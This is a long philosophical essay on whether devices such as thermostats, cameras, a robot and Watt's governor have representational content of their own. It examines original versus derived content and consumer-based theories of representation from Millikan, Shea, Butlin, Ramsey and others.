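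Adams explains part of the objection in a comment on *The Original/Derived Distinction in Criticisms of EMH* (2009), a blog post about whether a notebook can be part of someone's mind. Like Horst, he distinguishes causal derivation from a stronger kind, which he calls "semantic", and says that Dennett and others blur the two. In semantic derivation, one mind imposes a meaning on a symbol in another mind. Adams and Aizawa are not theists, so they think there was no earlier mind to impose meanings on the first mind on earth, and they conclude that it had only original content.

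The post suggests that Dennett may not believe in derived content either. On this reading, he thinks that treating something as a rational agent adds nothing to it but helps people describe real patterns in its behavior. This would fit the third claim, and it would also allow a solitary thinker to have beliefs, since the patterns don't require an audience. But Dennett then shouldn't say that human content is literally derived from the content of natural selection, because natural selection would have no content for humans to borrow.

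David Beisecker accepts much of Dennett's case and thinks Dennett won the debate with his opponents. He shares Dennett's hope of explaining how a purely mechanical thing can have a mind. But he thinks Dennett dismissed original content too quickly, and that philosophers can use the notion to distinguish grades of mind without making minds mysterious. The two thermostats suggest one way to do this. A simple thermostat's errors matter only to the people who want a warm room, while the improved one can detect and correct some of its own errors. A difference like this would come in degrees, so Dennett should be able to accept it.

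### When the robot outgrows its owner's plans

The robot's content is derived in the causal sense, since the sleeper's purposes helped to cause everything it later does. Natural selection also helped to cause human thoughts, so Dennett's parallel works in this sense. But then nearly everyone can accept his conclusion, because content derived in this sense can still be the thinker's own, as a child's thoughts are when she has learned something from her father.

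Genes don't intend or interpret anything, so Dennett's argument gives no reason to think that human content is derived in the stronger sense. The robot's content may not be derived in that sense either. Suppose that in 2290 the robot detects a five-year-old fuel depot and sets off toward it. Haugeland counted content as derivative only if it came from something else with the same content, and the sleeper has never had a thought about this depot.

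Suppose also that the capsule failed in 2150 and the robot never detected the sleeper's death. The robot would still need fuel, and it would still be wrong about the depot if the tanks were empty. By contrast, if the drinks machine's owners in Panama decided to accept only US quarters from tomorrow, the two-bitser would start making mistakes about quarter-balboas without any change inside it.

A client centrist could say that finding fuel counts as a success only because the sleeper wanted the robot to last. This is plausible on the robot's first day. But if the robot has spent a century changing how it searches and keeping the methods that worked, her wishes don't explain everything it has learned. They explain why it could learn, but its successes also help explain why it now responds as it does.

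Dretske suggested to Dennett that people could build an artifact that later acquired original content, but not one that had it from the start. Dennett thinks Dretske is looking for a sharp boundary in a gradual process. In his view, a history of dealing with the world matters mainly as a sign that a system can respond flexibly to new situations. If an engineer built an exact duplicate of the century-old robot, Dennett would credit both with the same abilities and so with equally real content, while Dretske would deny that the new one had any original content yet. But they could agree that the old robot has content of its own, even though its owner gave it its first functions. Content can therefore rest on an assigned function and still not be derived in the strong sense. The two-bitser's content is derived in that sense, because only its users make one coin right and the other wrong.

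## Who uses the signal, from the reader of a photograph to the switch in a thermostat

The coin detector in Dennett's drinks machine makes mistakes only because its owners want some coins and not others. Honeybees also respond to signals, but nobody owns those signals or decides what they should mean. Ruth Millikan's theory of content gives the user of a signal a central role in both cases. We can use it to ask whether anything inside a thermostat or a camera uses the states that seem to represent something, or whether only people use them.

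### The splash and the dance

When a beaver notices danger, it slaps its tail on the water, and other beavers nearby dive for cover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to explain Millikan's theory, on which every representation stands between a producer and at least one consumer. The beaver that slaps is the producer, and the beavers that dive are the consumers. The theory also requires that natural selection or learning designed producer and consumer to cooperate.

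Someone who wants to know what the splash means can work it out in three steps:

1. Find out what the consumer's response is for. Diving is for escaping from danger.
2. Consider the past occasions when diving achieved this, and so helped beavers that dive to survive and reproduce.
3. Ask what the splash had to correspond to on those occasions for diving to help. There had to be danger nearby.

That condition is the content of the splash. If a beaver slaps its tail at a drifting branch, the splash is false and the other beavers waste energy.

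Millikan calls such conditions "Normal", with a capital letter, because they don't have to be usual. Her example in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) is the blink reflex, which may go off uselessly many times before it keeps something out of the eye. The few useful blinks explain why animals still have the reflex. Similarly, a splash could mean danger even if most splashes were false alarms. Dretske's theory has more trouble with this, because it starts from indication and so needs background conditions under which a splash would guarantee danger.

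The splash also belongs to a set of related signals, each of which means danger at the place and time of the splash. Honeybees have a richer set. A bee returning from a source of nectar performs a dance in which the direction and length of the "waggle run" vary with the direction and distance of the nectar. In an example from Shea, two seconds of vertical waggling might correspond to nectar 400 meters away in the direction of the sun. The watching bees then fly that distance in that direction. If there is no nectar there, the dance has misrepresented the nectar's location.

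The bees don't need to understand any of this, because a consumer in this sense only has to react to a signal. The dance's content is correspondingly crude. Millikan (2008) points out in *Some Different Ways to Think* that bees can't use a dance to report where there is no nectar. An English translation of a dance has to mention nectar, the hive and the sun, but no part of the dance stands for any of them. The dance also both indicates where the nectar is and directs the watching bees there. Millikan calls such signals "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that faces both ways.

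### The furnace as a consumer

A household thermostat fits this description well. Its strip is the producer, the state of its contact is the signal, and the switch and furnace are the consumer. The furnace's job is to warm the house when it needs heat. Satisfied customers kept thermostats in production, and in their homes a closed contact usually occurred when the room needed heat. So a closed contact means something like "this room needs heat now", and it is also an instruction to run the furnace. An open contact means that the room needs no more heat now, which is false if a candle has warmed the strip and opened the contact in a cold room.

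Engineers designed the strip and the furnace to work together, and for Millikan the copying of successful thermostats can apparently substitute for natural selection or learning.

Looking at the consumer also helps with the anticipator, because it suggests that an open contact means that the room needs no more heat from the furnace. If it meant that the room is at 20 °C, every early stop would be an error. Stopping early kept rooms comfortable because the heat already in the system was enough to finish warming them. That explains why it was a good time to stop, even though the rooms had not yet reached 20 °C. The same content fits a summer afternoon, when the contact is open although the furnace hasn't run at all.

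Millikan's theory may put too much into a signal's content. A furnace needs oxygen, so perhaps a thermostat's closed contact means that there is oxygen in the air. Defenders can reply that a signal's content includes only conditions specific to that signal, and there is oxygen in the air whether the contact is open or closed. Running the furnace also does little good if someone has left the front door open, so perhaps the closed contact means that the door is shut. Critics make the same point about frogs, which gain nothing from catching an infected fly. Millikan answers that a frog's signal could mean "uninfected food" only if the frog's visual system, the producer, had the job of responding to whether food is infected, and no information about infection reaches the frog's eyes. Similarly, the thermostat's strip can't detect an open door except by getting cold. This answer gives the producer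 a part in determining content, and Millikan rejects the common description of her view as one on which only the consumer matters.

Paul Pietroski's objection is harder to answer. He imagines color-blind creatures called kimu, some of which inherit a mechanism that puts them in a certain brain state when they see red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. The mechanism spreads only because the climb keeps them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan's theory seems to imply that the brain state means there are no predators around, but it seems much more natural to say it means that something is red. The thermostat raises a similar problem, because the strip responds only to its own temperature but its signal is supposed to be about what the room needs. The problem is less troubling there, since the strip's temperature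 usually follows the room's and the thermostat has no desires that would suggest a different content.

Even if a signal must have a consumer to have content, the consumer doesn't have to be present when the signal occurs. A beaver's splash still means danger if all the other beavers have left the pond, because its function comes from earlier splashes. Millikan describes a similar case within a single animal. For the first few days of its life, a rat pup that feels a nipple against its face turns and sucks whether or not it is hungry. Later it does this only when hungry. When an older pup is full, the same signal occurs without leading to sucking, and Millikan counts this as perceiving something the pup could do. By the same reasoning, a thermostat used as a paperweight may still misrepresent the room, unless content requires a consumer connected to the signal at the time. Some philosophers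 also set stricter conditions for being a consumer, which a furnace might not meet.

### Readers outside the device

Nothing inside a mercury thermometer responds to the height of the column. Its consumers are people, as are those of a simple camera. The consumers of a bee's dance are also outside the dancing bee, and nobody thinks the dance is about nectar only because an audience interprets it that way. So the location of the consumers may not show that a thermometer's content is derived while a thermostat's is not.

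How the consumer's response helps to fix the content matters more. A watching bee flies off in a certain direction, and the dance is about nectar because such flights were beneficial in the past. The bee doesn't need to think about what the dance means, whereas a nurse who reads "39" on a thermometer does interpret the reading. She can conclude that her patient has a fever because she understands numerals and knows what thermometers are for.

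Millikan's theory also covers things that people read, such as maps and sentences. She holds that speakers keep using words in certain patterns because of the effects those patterns have had on hearers, and that hearers keep responding as they do because doing so has often benefited them. A word's public function can therefore differ from what a particular speaker intends by it, as when someone lies. Thermometers could be similar. Manufacturers keep printing the same scale because readers keep using it successfully, and a nurse who misreads it doesn't change what it means.

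Readers use a thermometer successfully by forming true beliefs about temperature. On Millikan's account, ordinary statements also function to produce true beliefs. To explain the thermometer's content, we therefore have to mention beliefs that already have content, while we don't have to do so for the bee dance. This is a good reason to call the thermometer's content derived, even though no single reader controls it. The thermostat is more like the dance in this respect, because the furnace has no beliefs and the householder never looks at the switch contact.

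### What a photograph is of

What a photograph is of and what it shows its subject as depend on different things. Dretske's example was a blurred picture of a black horse. He borrowed the term "black-horse picture" from the philosopher Nelson Goodman for a picture whose subject is identifiably a black horse. He even allows for a white-cow picture of a black horse. He thinks perception works in a similar way. If someone mistakes a bush for a crouching animal, he has a representation of a bush, but it represents the bush as an animal.

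A photograph doesn't need a consumer to be of something. If light from a particular horse formed the image, the picture is of that horse even if nobody ever looks at it. But the picture also can't misrepresent which thing it is of. If someone labels a photograph of Judy with her twin's name, the label is false, but the picture is still of Judy.

A photograph can show its subject as something it isn't, for instance when a black horse looks like a white cow. This kind of error seems to depend on viewers, because a picture shows something as a black horse only if a horse can be identified in it, and no part of a simple camera identifies horses. A screen or printer responds to the camera's numbers, so it might count as a consumer of the signal. But its job is to produce a pattern of colored dots, which it can do equally well with a photograph of a horse, a photograph of a plywood horse or random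 speckles. Manufacturers make screens this way because viewers can recognize things in the results.

Roger Scruton, in *Photography and Representation*, argues that photographs don't really represent their subjects. He compares an ideal painting with an ideal photograph. A painting of a man doesn't have to be of any particular man, because its subject depends on what the artist intended. A photograph has to be of something that existed, because its relation to its subject is causal. Photographers usually have intentions too, but Scruton doesn't think these are essential to that relation. If a camera went off by accident, it would still take a picture of whatever was in front of it. Scruton would call a photograph of a model dressed as Venus a photograph of a representation of Venus, not a photographic representation of her.

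Scruton uses "representation" narrowly. For him, a representation expresses someone's thought about its subject, so a bee's dance wouldn't be one either. His argument is mainly about whether photography can be an art in the way painting is. *The Real Challenge to Photography (as Communicative Representational Art)* finds it unclear what his argument is, but defends a related conclusion, that authentic photography cannot fully develop as a communicative representational art. Still, Scruton's point about causes applies to cameras more generally. Insofar as a photograph is only a causal trace of a horse, it can't be false, though it can mislead people, as a hoofprint can.

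Many critics reply that real photographs are unlike Scruton's ideal one, because photographers choose the lens, the framing and the moment, and often alter the picture afterward. Scruton can accept this, because his ideal photograph is a deliberate simplification. A stronger reply is that a causal process can also express a thought. In Dretske's terms, light from a photographed horse is the triggering cause of the picture. The photographer is a structuring cause, because her choices explain why the camera was set up to turn that light into that picture. Another reply is that light on a sensor doesn't produce a visible picture by itself. The same recorded numbers can produce a dark image or a bright one, and somebody has to choose between them, even if only the engineer who wrote the camera's default settings.

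In his 1984 article "Transparent Pictures", Kendall Walton argued that people who look at a photograph literally see the thing in it, as they do when they look in a mirror or through a telescope. He based this claim on how photographs are caused. If a photographed horse had been lying down, the photograph would have looked different whatever the photographer believed. A drawing depends on the artist's beliefs, so an artist who hallucinates a second horse may draw two, but her camera would record only one.

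Walton knew that this kind of dependence isn't enough for seeing. A machine could print accurate verbal descriptions of whatever was in front of it, but reading them wouldn't be seeing the scene. He explains the difference by the mistakes that viewers and readers tend to make. A viewer is more likely to confuse a house with a barn, which looks similar, while a reader is more likely to confuse the word "house" with "hearse".

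Critics such as Gregory Currie and Noël Carroll reply that seeing something normally lets a person tell where it is in relation to her own body, and that a photograph in an album doesn't. Walton could answer that someone can see a thing in a series of mirrors without knowing where it is. He also doesn't deny that photographs represent things, so they may still have content on his view. But if people see through photographs, a viewer who mistakes the black horse for a white cow has misperceived the horse, much as she might in a dirty mirror. Her mistake then gives no reason to think that the camera itself has misrepresented the horse.

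### A camera that uses its own readings

Besides recording a scene, many cameras measure its light and use the reading to set how long the shutter stays open. A simple automatic exposure system works well if the scene is, on average, a middling gray. If a black horse fills the frame, little light reaches the meter, the shutter stays open too long and the horse comes out gray. If snow fills the frame, the shutter closes too soon and the snow also comes out gray.

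The light reading has a consumer inside the camera, the mechanism that times the shutter. That mechanism has usually produced good pictures because low readings have usually come from dimly lit scenes. On Millikan's theory, a low reading therefore plausibly means the scene is dimly lit. When a black horse in bright sunshine causes a low reading, the reading is false, just as the thermostat's signal is false when a candle warms the strip. Someone could object that the meter correctly measured the light that reached it, but the strip also correctly registered its own temperature.

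The camera's light reading still isn't about a horse, because the exposure system would respond in the same way to a black curtain. A component inside the camera that uses the light reading may give that reading content, but the finished photograph is a black-horse picture only because viewers can recognize a black horse in it.

People's purposes are harder to ignore in autofocus. In one common method, the camera moves its lens, measures the contrast in part of the image and stops where the contrast is greatest, because blurred edges have less contrast. If a wire fence stands in front of the horse, the camera may focus on the fence. This is a mistake if the photographer wanted a picture of the horse, but not if she wanted one of the fence. The lens motor is an internal consumer of the signal, but the photographer's wishes determine whether the camera has focused correctly.

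Many cameras let the photographer select a point in the frame to focus on, but her opinion doesn't determine whether the object there is in focus. Similarly, a householder can set a thermostat to 20 °C, but she doesn't decide whether the room needs heat to reach that temperature. People can therefore set a device's target without deciding whether its signals are accurate.

### Representing for someone

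In *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, Vincent Müller (2007) is more doubtful about thermostats. He distinguishes a representation for someone from a representation "per se". When we ask whether a squiggle on paper is a representation, we normally mean whether it represents something for someone, but with a set of switches or a pattern of brain activity, we mean whether it has the function of representing in a larger system.

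One of Müller's examples is the Weather Rock, which hangs from a tree outside a club in Australia. A sign explains that if the rock is wet, it is raining, and if the rock is swinging, it is windy. The rock also expands slightly in the heat, but this is much harder to read. He separates three cases:

- Something may carry information that a person can infer, as smoke does about fire.
- Something may represent for a person, as an "F" on a student's work means that the student has failed.
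- Something may represent because it has that function in itself, if there are such functions. A pattern of brain activity that represents heat on a fingertip would be an example.

Müller says that the bimetallic strip in a thermostat has the function of measuring temperature because someone put it there to do that. He therefore classes it with the Weather Rock, as a representation for the people who use the thermostat. He thinks the strip would seem to lose that function if they used it for something else. But he doesn't claim that brains are clearly different. He suggests that an evolved function may be only one among many, and leaves open whether anything has a function in itself.

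The Weather Rock and the strip seem less alike when we consider what uses their states. The rock's wetness serves as a weather signal only when somebody looks at it and draws a conclusion, whereas the strip's curvature controls the furnace without anyone looking at it. People use the whole thermostat for a purpose, but that doesn't mean they use the strip's state as a sign of anything. By Müller's test for switches, the strip looks like a good candidate for having representational content, because it has the function of indicating temperature in a larger system. He doubts whether that function belongs to the thermostat itself, and the fact that something uses the strip's state doesn't settle this.

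Müller also thinks that how much a machine's state looks like a representation to people makes no difference to whether the machine has representations. The number 20 in a computer's memory, for example, looks more like one than the setting of a simple circuit does. By the same reasoning, a camera's long list of numbers isn't a better candidate for a representation than a thermostat's single contact just because it looks more like a description.

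### Content without consumers

Shea agrees that consumers help explain the content of animal signals, but he denies that all representations need them. His main reason is that it is hard to find a principled way to identify consumers in the brain. Behavior often depends on several interacting representations. The animal as a whole relies on their interaction, but there may be no separate part that takes them all as input and produces the behavior.

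The reply that each stage of processing in the brain is a consumer of signals from the stage before faces two problems. First, Millikan's theory explains content by what makes the consumer's output successful, but the output of most stages is another representation, whose success may have to consist partly in accuracy. The theory would then assume the kind of thing it is supposed to explain. Second, the brain doesn't divide neatly into stages, because some connections run backward or sideways and others skip stages. Shea doesn't consider this argument decisive, but he counts it as an advantage of his own theory that it doesn't need consumers.

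His thermostat with two sensors can illustrate the problem. Suppose a circuit combines the readings for sunlight and thermal expansion, then adjusts the radiator valve and the air vent. The valve and the vent respond only to the combined result, so they don't seem to be consumers of the sunlight reading. The circuit does respond to that reading, but it produces only another signal. On Shea's theory, we don't have to decide which part is the consumer. The sunlight reading can have content because its correlation with sunlight helps explain how the whole device keeps the room's temperature steady.

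Shea doesn't require a consumer, but he still requires a system that produces some outcome and a correlation that helps explain its success, so not every reliable instrument has content of its own. A thermometer's correlation with temperature explains a nurse's success in treating a fever, not any success of the thermometer's. The same is true of a camera that only records. Shea and Millikan can therefore agree about these devices while disagreeing about how brain states get their content. They may still disagree about a thermostat with only a bimetallic strip, because the furnace is an obvious consumer but the thermostat apparently has no task function by Shea's standard.

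## When a signal is only a link in a chain of causes

In Ruth Millikan's theory, a furnace is a consumer of the thermostat's signal, but many philosophers think the theory counts too many things as representations. Plenty of mechanisms have a producer and a consumer in her sense, and in some of them it seems absurd to say that the state passing between the two is about anything. If a thermostat is just another mechanism of this kind, then when a candle warms its strip in a cold room, the open contact is only a link in a chain of causes that leads to an unwanted result, and it doesn't misrepresent the room.

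### A pistol and a kidney

The philosopher Patrick Butlin gives the example of a flintlock pistol. Pulling the trigger moves a rod, which makes a flint strike a piece of steel. The resulting spark lights the powder, and the pistol fires. The trigger, rod, flint and steel have the function of producing a spark when someone pulls the trigger, and the powder has the function of exploding when the spark touches it. So the spark has a producer and a consumer, but hardly anyone would say that it represents the trigger as pulled or instructs the powder to explode.

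People who use Millikan's theory to show that thermostats represent can't reply that the theory is mainly about living things, because gunsmiths copied successful pistols just as manufacturers copied successful thermostats. Animals also contain similar mechanisms, and Peter Schulte's example is the hormone vasopressin. When the blood becomes too concentrated, a part of the brain called the hypothalamus releases vasopressin, which makes the kidneys return more water to the blood. For the sake of argument, Butlin assumes that only one kind of stimulus makes the hypothalamus release the hormone, and that the kidneys save extra water only when the hormone is present. On these assumptions, vasopressin works much like the spark, and Millikan's theory implies that it represents the blood as too concentrated.

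Butlin objects that talk of representation here sounds odd and also seems to add nothing to the explanation. Suppose one physiologist says that vasopressin represents the blood as too concentrated and so makes the kidneys save water. Another says that concentrated blood causes the release of vasopressin, which makes the kidneys save water, and that the mechanism evolved to do this. The second explanation seems just as informative. It can also account for failures. If a drug that imitates vasopressin makes the kidneys save water when the blood is already dilute, a doctor can say that the drug has interfered with the mechanism's function, without adding that anything was false.

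Butlin allows that some genuine representations may be so simple that calling them representations explains very little. But he thinks that if a theory covers many such cases, philosophers have a reason to look for a narrower class of states that have more in common.

### Ramsey's job description

William Ramsey makes a more general demand in Ramsey (2007), *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of a book on cognitive science. He argues that people who posit representations inside a system must explain what those states do *as* representations. He calls this the "job description challenge". Suppose a biologist claims that an organ contains a pump but, when asked how it works, says only that it absorbs a certain chemical. A pump has to move material from one place to another, so the biologist has described a sponge, and it is a mistake to call it a pump even if it is vital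 to the organ.

To meet the challenge, a theory has to explain how a state serves as a representation as well as where its content comes from. A compass needle's content may come from its dependence on magnetic north, but the needle serves as a representation because a hiker can look at it and learn which way north is. Someone could understand the magnetism fully without knowing that people navigate with compasses. No one inside a thermostat or a brain reads its states as the hiker reads the needle, so a theory has to explain what takes the hiker's place.

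Ramsey thinks Millikan leaves this partly unexplained, because it isn't clear what it means for something inside a brain to consume a representation. He thinks Dretske does explain what a representation does, but in terms that also fit things that represent nothing. Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, describes Ramsey's example of a gun's firing pin. The pin reliably connects pulling the trigger to firing the round, and gunmakers put it there for that reason, but it doesn't represent the trigger. Ramsey also gives the example of a tree he plants in his yard for shade. The length of the tree's shadow depends on the sun's position, and he planted the tree because of that dependence, but he uses the shadow only as shade, not as a sign of where the sun is.

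A firing pin only passes on the shooter's push, while a thermostat adjusts a furnace to a condition that changes on its own. A defender of the thermostat might point to this difference, but it isn't enough to answer the objection, because vasopressin also adjusts the kidneys to a changing condition.

Ramsey accepts internal representations when they belong to a model of something. A person can plan a drive with a map because the lines on the map are arranged like the roads, and a rat might use something similar in its brain to find its way through a maze. Ramsey thinks the parts of the rat's model stand in for parts of the maze, because the match between the two explains the rat's success. But he thinks detectors, such as brain cells that respond to edges in a scene, are usually just links in a causal chain.

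Sprevak replies that a detector can be part of a model. A cell that responds to edges may help a person build a model of the room, and its activity can then stand in for an edge when she plans how to cross the room. The cell's activity could therefore be a representation because of its role in the larger system, even if detecting edges isn't enough to make it one. This reply doesn't extend to a plain thermostat, which has no larger model for its strip to contribute to.

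In *Representations gone mental*, Morgan (2013) doubts that detectors and models are really distinct. He argues that anything that meets a careful definition of one also meets a careful definition of the other, and that plants contain such things. The thermostat's strip helps show why the distinction is hard to draw. Each temperature bends the strip by a different amount, and the bends come in the same order as the temperatures, so the strip could count as a very simple model of them. Morgan thinks that distinctively mental representation, the kind involved in memory and imagination, requires something richer than detectors or models of this sort, so he doesn't conclude that thermostats have minds.

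Ramsey objects that detection is found throughout nature, even in immune systems and thermostats. In *Representation and Mental Representation*, Rupert replies that electrical forces are found everywhere too, yet they help to explain how cells transcribe DNA. In his view, a detector becomes a mental representation when it helps to produce intelligent behavior as part of a system with distinctively cognitive processes, such as certain kinds of learning. He takes no position on whether detectors outside such systems represent anything. His argument may therefore answer Ramsey's objection for the brain's edge detectors, but it gives no reason to think that a thermostat's strip is about the room.

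*Representation Re-construed* explains differently why scientists talk about representations in brains but not in guns. On this account, they ascribe representations only to systems that they see as organisms, with goals, behavior that promotes those goals, and mechanisms that produce the behavior. It is hard to see a gun this way. Herbert, a robot that wandered around an MIT laboratory collecting soda cans, is a borderline case. A thermostat would presumably be another, since people easily say that it is trying to keep the house warm. This may be a good account of how scientists use the word, but it makes whether a device counts as having representations depend partly on how observers see it. It therefore doesn't help much in deciding whether a thermostat has content regardless of what anyone thinks of it.

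### Many stimuli, one distant condition

Kim Sterelny, Tyler Burge and Schulte suggest that a theory can exclude cases like vasopressin by requiring more of whatever produces the signal. Schulte defends a version on which a representation must come from a process that has the function of producing it when some distant condition holds. The process must also be able to produce it in response to a range of different stimuli that each indicate that condition.

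The piping plover, a small shorebird, performs a distraction display when it sees a predator. The light that reaches its eyes from a fox varies with the fox's distance, its posture and the weather, but the plover can detect the predator despite this variation. Psychologists call this ability "perceptual constancy".

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit distinguish an explanation that gives the exact sequence of events from one that identifies what would have led to the same result even if those events had been different. The plover would still have performed its display if the fox had come from the other side, although different light would have reached its eyes. Saying that the plover represents a predator therefore explains more than describing the light on one occasion would. If only one kind of stimulus leads to the release of vasopressin, saying that the hormone represents something adds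 no explanation of this kind.

This condition also helps decide whether a thermostat's signal is about the room or only about the strip. If a device could detect a cold room in several quite different ways, the room's temperature would be the obvious thing its stimuli had in common.

Burge and Schulte disagree about how much this achieves. Burge thinks theories built from indication and function count far too many things as representations, and he treats representation as a basic psychological kind that philosophers shouldn't try to reduce to anything else. Schulte agrees that a theory shouldn't include too much, but he thinks one based on functions can avoid this by adding a condition on how the state is produced.

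Butlin objects that Schulte's condition excludes some genuine representations. When honeybees smell a familiar flower scent in the hive, they may fly to a place where those flowers grow. A bee presumably detects each scent in only one way, when a particular mixture of chemicals reaches its antennae, so the resulting state fails the condition. But whether and where the bee flies also depends on its memory of where the flowers are, and rewards can change its behavior. Butlin thinks the bee's state represents the scent because of how the bee uses that state. He denies that Schulte's condition is necessary for representation, but not that it might be sufficient.

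### Registering a signal and producing a response

Butlin's own proposal concerns the consumer. In some species, ants respond fairly automatically to a chemical alarm signal by rushing toward its source, but they can also turn and run for many other reasons. The powder in a pistol lacks this kind of independence. Butlin wants to explain the difference without assuming that ants have thoughts, and he begins by rejecting two simpler conditions.

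One proposal requires a consumer to be able to respond to the same signal in more than one way. Butlin tests it with silk trees, which fold their leaves together at night. A chemical called leaf-closing factor acts on channels in the cells at the base of each leaf. Potassium flows through the channels, water follows, and the cells change size, which moves the leaf. Suppose the tree could also make a second chemical that kept the leaf open by blocking this effect. The same amount of leaf-closing factor would then sometimes close the leaf and sometimes not, and both results could be part of how the tree is supposed to work. But the cells would be no more active than before, and calling the chemical a representation would still add nothing to the explanation.

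The other condition is that a consumer can produce the same behavior in response to something else. Butlin imagines a second organ that detects concentrated blood and releases its own hormone, which also makes the kidneys save water. Synthetic versions of vasopressin already have this effect on the kidneys. With the second organ, the kidneys would meet the condition, although vasopressin would act on them exactly as it does now.

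Butlin's preferred condition requires two mechanisms to be separate for at least one behavior that the signal causes. The first is the narrowest mechanism that has the function of behaving differently depending on whether the signal occurs. The second is the narrowest mechanism that has the function of producing the behavior that the signal causes. They are separate if neither is part of the other, though they may share some parts or both belong to a larger mechanism.

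In the silk tree, the potassium channels that register the chemical are part of the joint that moves the leaf, so the chemical fails the test. The ant's alarm signal passes because one mechanism in the ant detects the chemical and another moves its legs, as it also does when the ant is looking for food.

The condition is there to allow two separate explanations. A biologist can explain how an ant runs without mentioning the alarm, and can then explain how the alarm makes it run at the right time and in the right direction. Butlin thinks talk of representation is especially good for explaining how behavior comes to fit the circumstances. In the kidney case, he says, the release of vasopressin is simply part of how the animal saves water, so there isn't a second thing to explain.

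Butlin admits that the condition is harder to apply inside a brain. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex seems to represent how rewarding various outcomes would be. Other areas use this activity to estimate which action is best, and the motor system then carries out the action. If we treat the person's movement as the behavior, the condition holds, because the mechanism that selects the action is separate from the one that carries it out. But if we treat the production of the estimates as the behavior, the condition may not hold, because the same mechanism may both register the activity and produce the estimates.

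### The arms of Watt's governor

Philosophers have had a similar argument about James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running at a constant speed. The engine's flywheel turns an upright spindle that has two hinged arms, each ending in a metal ball. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

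Timothy van Gelder used the governor in 1995 to argue that minds might work without computing or representing anything. He compared it with an imaginary computerized governor that measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates how far to move the valve, moves it and starts again. The real governor has no such steps. People are tempted to say that the angle of its arms represents the engine's speed, but van Gelder thought this was a mistake, and gave four reasons:

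- Standard explanations of the governor never mention representations.
- Even if the angle correlates with the speed, correlation isn't enough for representation.
- The angle doesn't really correlate with the speed, except when the engine is running steadily.
- The angle and the speed continuously affect each other, and this relationship is too complex for the idea of one thing standing for another.

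Some simple mathematics helps to explain the point about correlation. Van Gelder gives this equation for the arms:

θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the vertical, θ′ is how fast the angle is changing, and θ″ is the arms' angular acceleration. The engine's speed is ω, and n relates it to the speed of the spindle. Gravity is g, the length of the arms is l, and friction is r. The three terms on the right describe how spinning pushes the arms outward, how gravity pulls them inward, and how friction damps their motion.

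When the engine runs steadily with its arms raised, the angle stops changing, and the equation reduces to cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). If the arms are 35 centimeters long, they settle at about 45 degrees when the spindle makes 60 turns a minute, and at about 54 degrees when it makes 66. Each steady speed therefore has a definite angle. But if the spindle suddenly speeds up from 60 turns to 66, the arms take time to rise, so for a moment they are still at about 45 degrees, which is too low for the new speed.

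Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replies that the arm angle does represent the engine's speed. In his view, representation involves something represented, a state that represents it, and a user of that state. The user here is the valve mechanism, which relies on the angle to adjust the steam to the engine's speed. Because he requires a user, Bechtel agrees with van Gelder that correlation isn't enough for representation. He thinks the lag doesn't matter much, since a representation can be out of date and so partly wrong. He also sees no reason why a state can't stand in for something it helps to change. A thermostat's signal, for example, changes the room temperature it is supposed to represent.

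Bechtel's answer to van Gelder's first reason is less convincing. He says that people can explain the governor in representational terms without using the word "representation". The flywheel's speed can't move the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn the speed into something that could. To understand the device, people have to see that the angle stands in for the speed. But a gunsmith could say something similar about a pistol. A finger on a trigger can't light powder directly, so the flint and steel turn its movement into a spark, which can. If Bechtel's argument shows that the governor's arms represent, it may show that the spark does too.

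In a related challenge, Anthony Chemero asked what people learn by calling the arm angle a representation once they have equations that describe the governor's behavior. One possible answer is that the two descriptions don't compete, because the equations describe in detail how the representation works. That answer would make it consistent to use both descriptions, but it doesn't show that explaining the governor requires more than the equations.

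Tonneau (2011), in *Metaphor and Truth*, thinks van Gelder and Bechtel probably disagreed because they had different conceptions of representation. He quotes Haselager, de Groot and van Rappard (2003), who concluded that cognitive science needed stricter definitions because its existing concepts allowed opposite answers about such a simple machine. Tonneau himself doubts that any concept of internal representation is useful in science. A less drastic response is to apply stricter definitions to particular machines and see whether they give clear answers.

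### Four devices compared

Suppose a more elaborate thermostat has a bimetallic strip, an infrared sensor pointed at the far wall, and a device that measures temperature by timing a pulse of sound across the room, since sound travels faster in warmer air. A circuit estimates the room's temperature by taking the median of the three readings. A controller compares this estimate with the setting and turns on the furnace, the air conditioner or neither.

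The table lists a verdict on one state in each device. "Stated" means an author gives the verdict, and "inferred" means it follows from applying the condition.

| Device and state | Has a producer and a consumer | Can arise through several kinds of stimulus | Separate mechanisms register it and produce the behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pistol: the spark | Yes (stated) | No (inferred) | No (stated) |
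| Governor: the arm angle | Yes (stated) | No (inferred) | Unclear (inferred) |
| Plain thermostat: the closed contact | Yes (inferred) | No (inferred) | No, with ordinary wiring (inferred) |
| Thermostat with three sensors: the temperature estimate | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |

Butlin states the two verdicts marked for the pistol, and Bechtel states the one for the governor. The conditions in the table don't distinguish original from derived content, since a device could meet all of them even if people had given it every function it has.

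The plain thermostat still fails Butlin's condition if someone can also turn the furnace on by hand, provided the hand switch sends current to the same control board as the thermostat. When the thermostat's contact closes, the board responds by opening the gas valve and lighting the burner. The hand switch lets the furnace heat the house without the thermostat's signal, but this doesn't establish that the mechanism that makes the heat is separate from the one that registers the signal. The board is still part of the narrowest mechanism that makes heat. Like the second hormone that Butlin imagined, the switch gives the furnace another way to start but doesn't separate the two mechanisms.

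It could pass if the hand control bypassed the board, for example by letting someone open the gas valve and light the burner with a match. The furnace could then make heat without the board, which would no longer be part of the narrowest mechanism for heating. But it would be strange if whether a contact upstairs was about anything depended on a spare gas tap in the basement.

The verdict also seems to change if we apply the condition to the bend in the strip instead of the closed contact. The contact registers the bend, and the contact is on the wall, not in the furnace, so the contact and the furnace look like separate mechanisms even without a hand switch. But a similar argument works for the pistol. The flint and steel register the movement of the rod, the powder fires the ball, and neither mechanism seems to be part of the other. The rod's movement would then meet the condition even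 though the spark does not.

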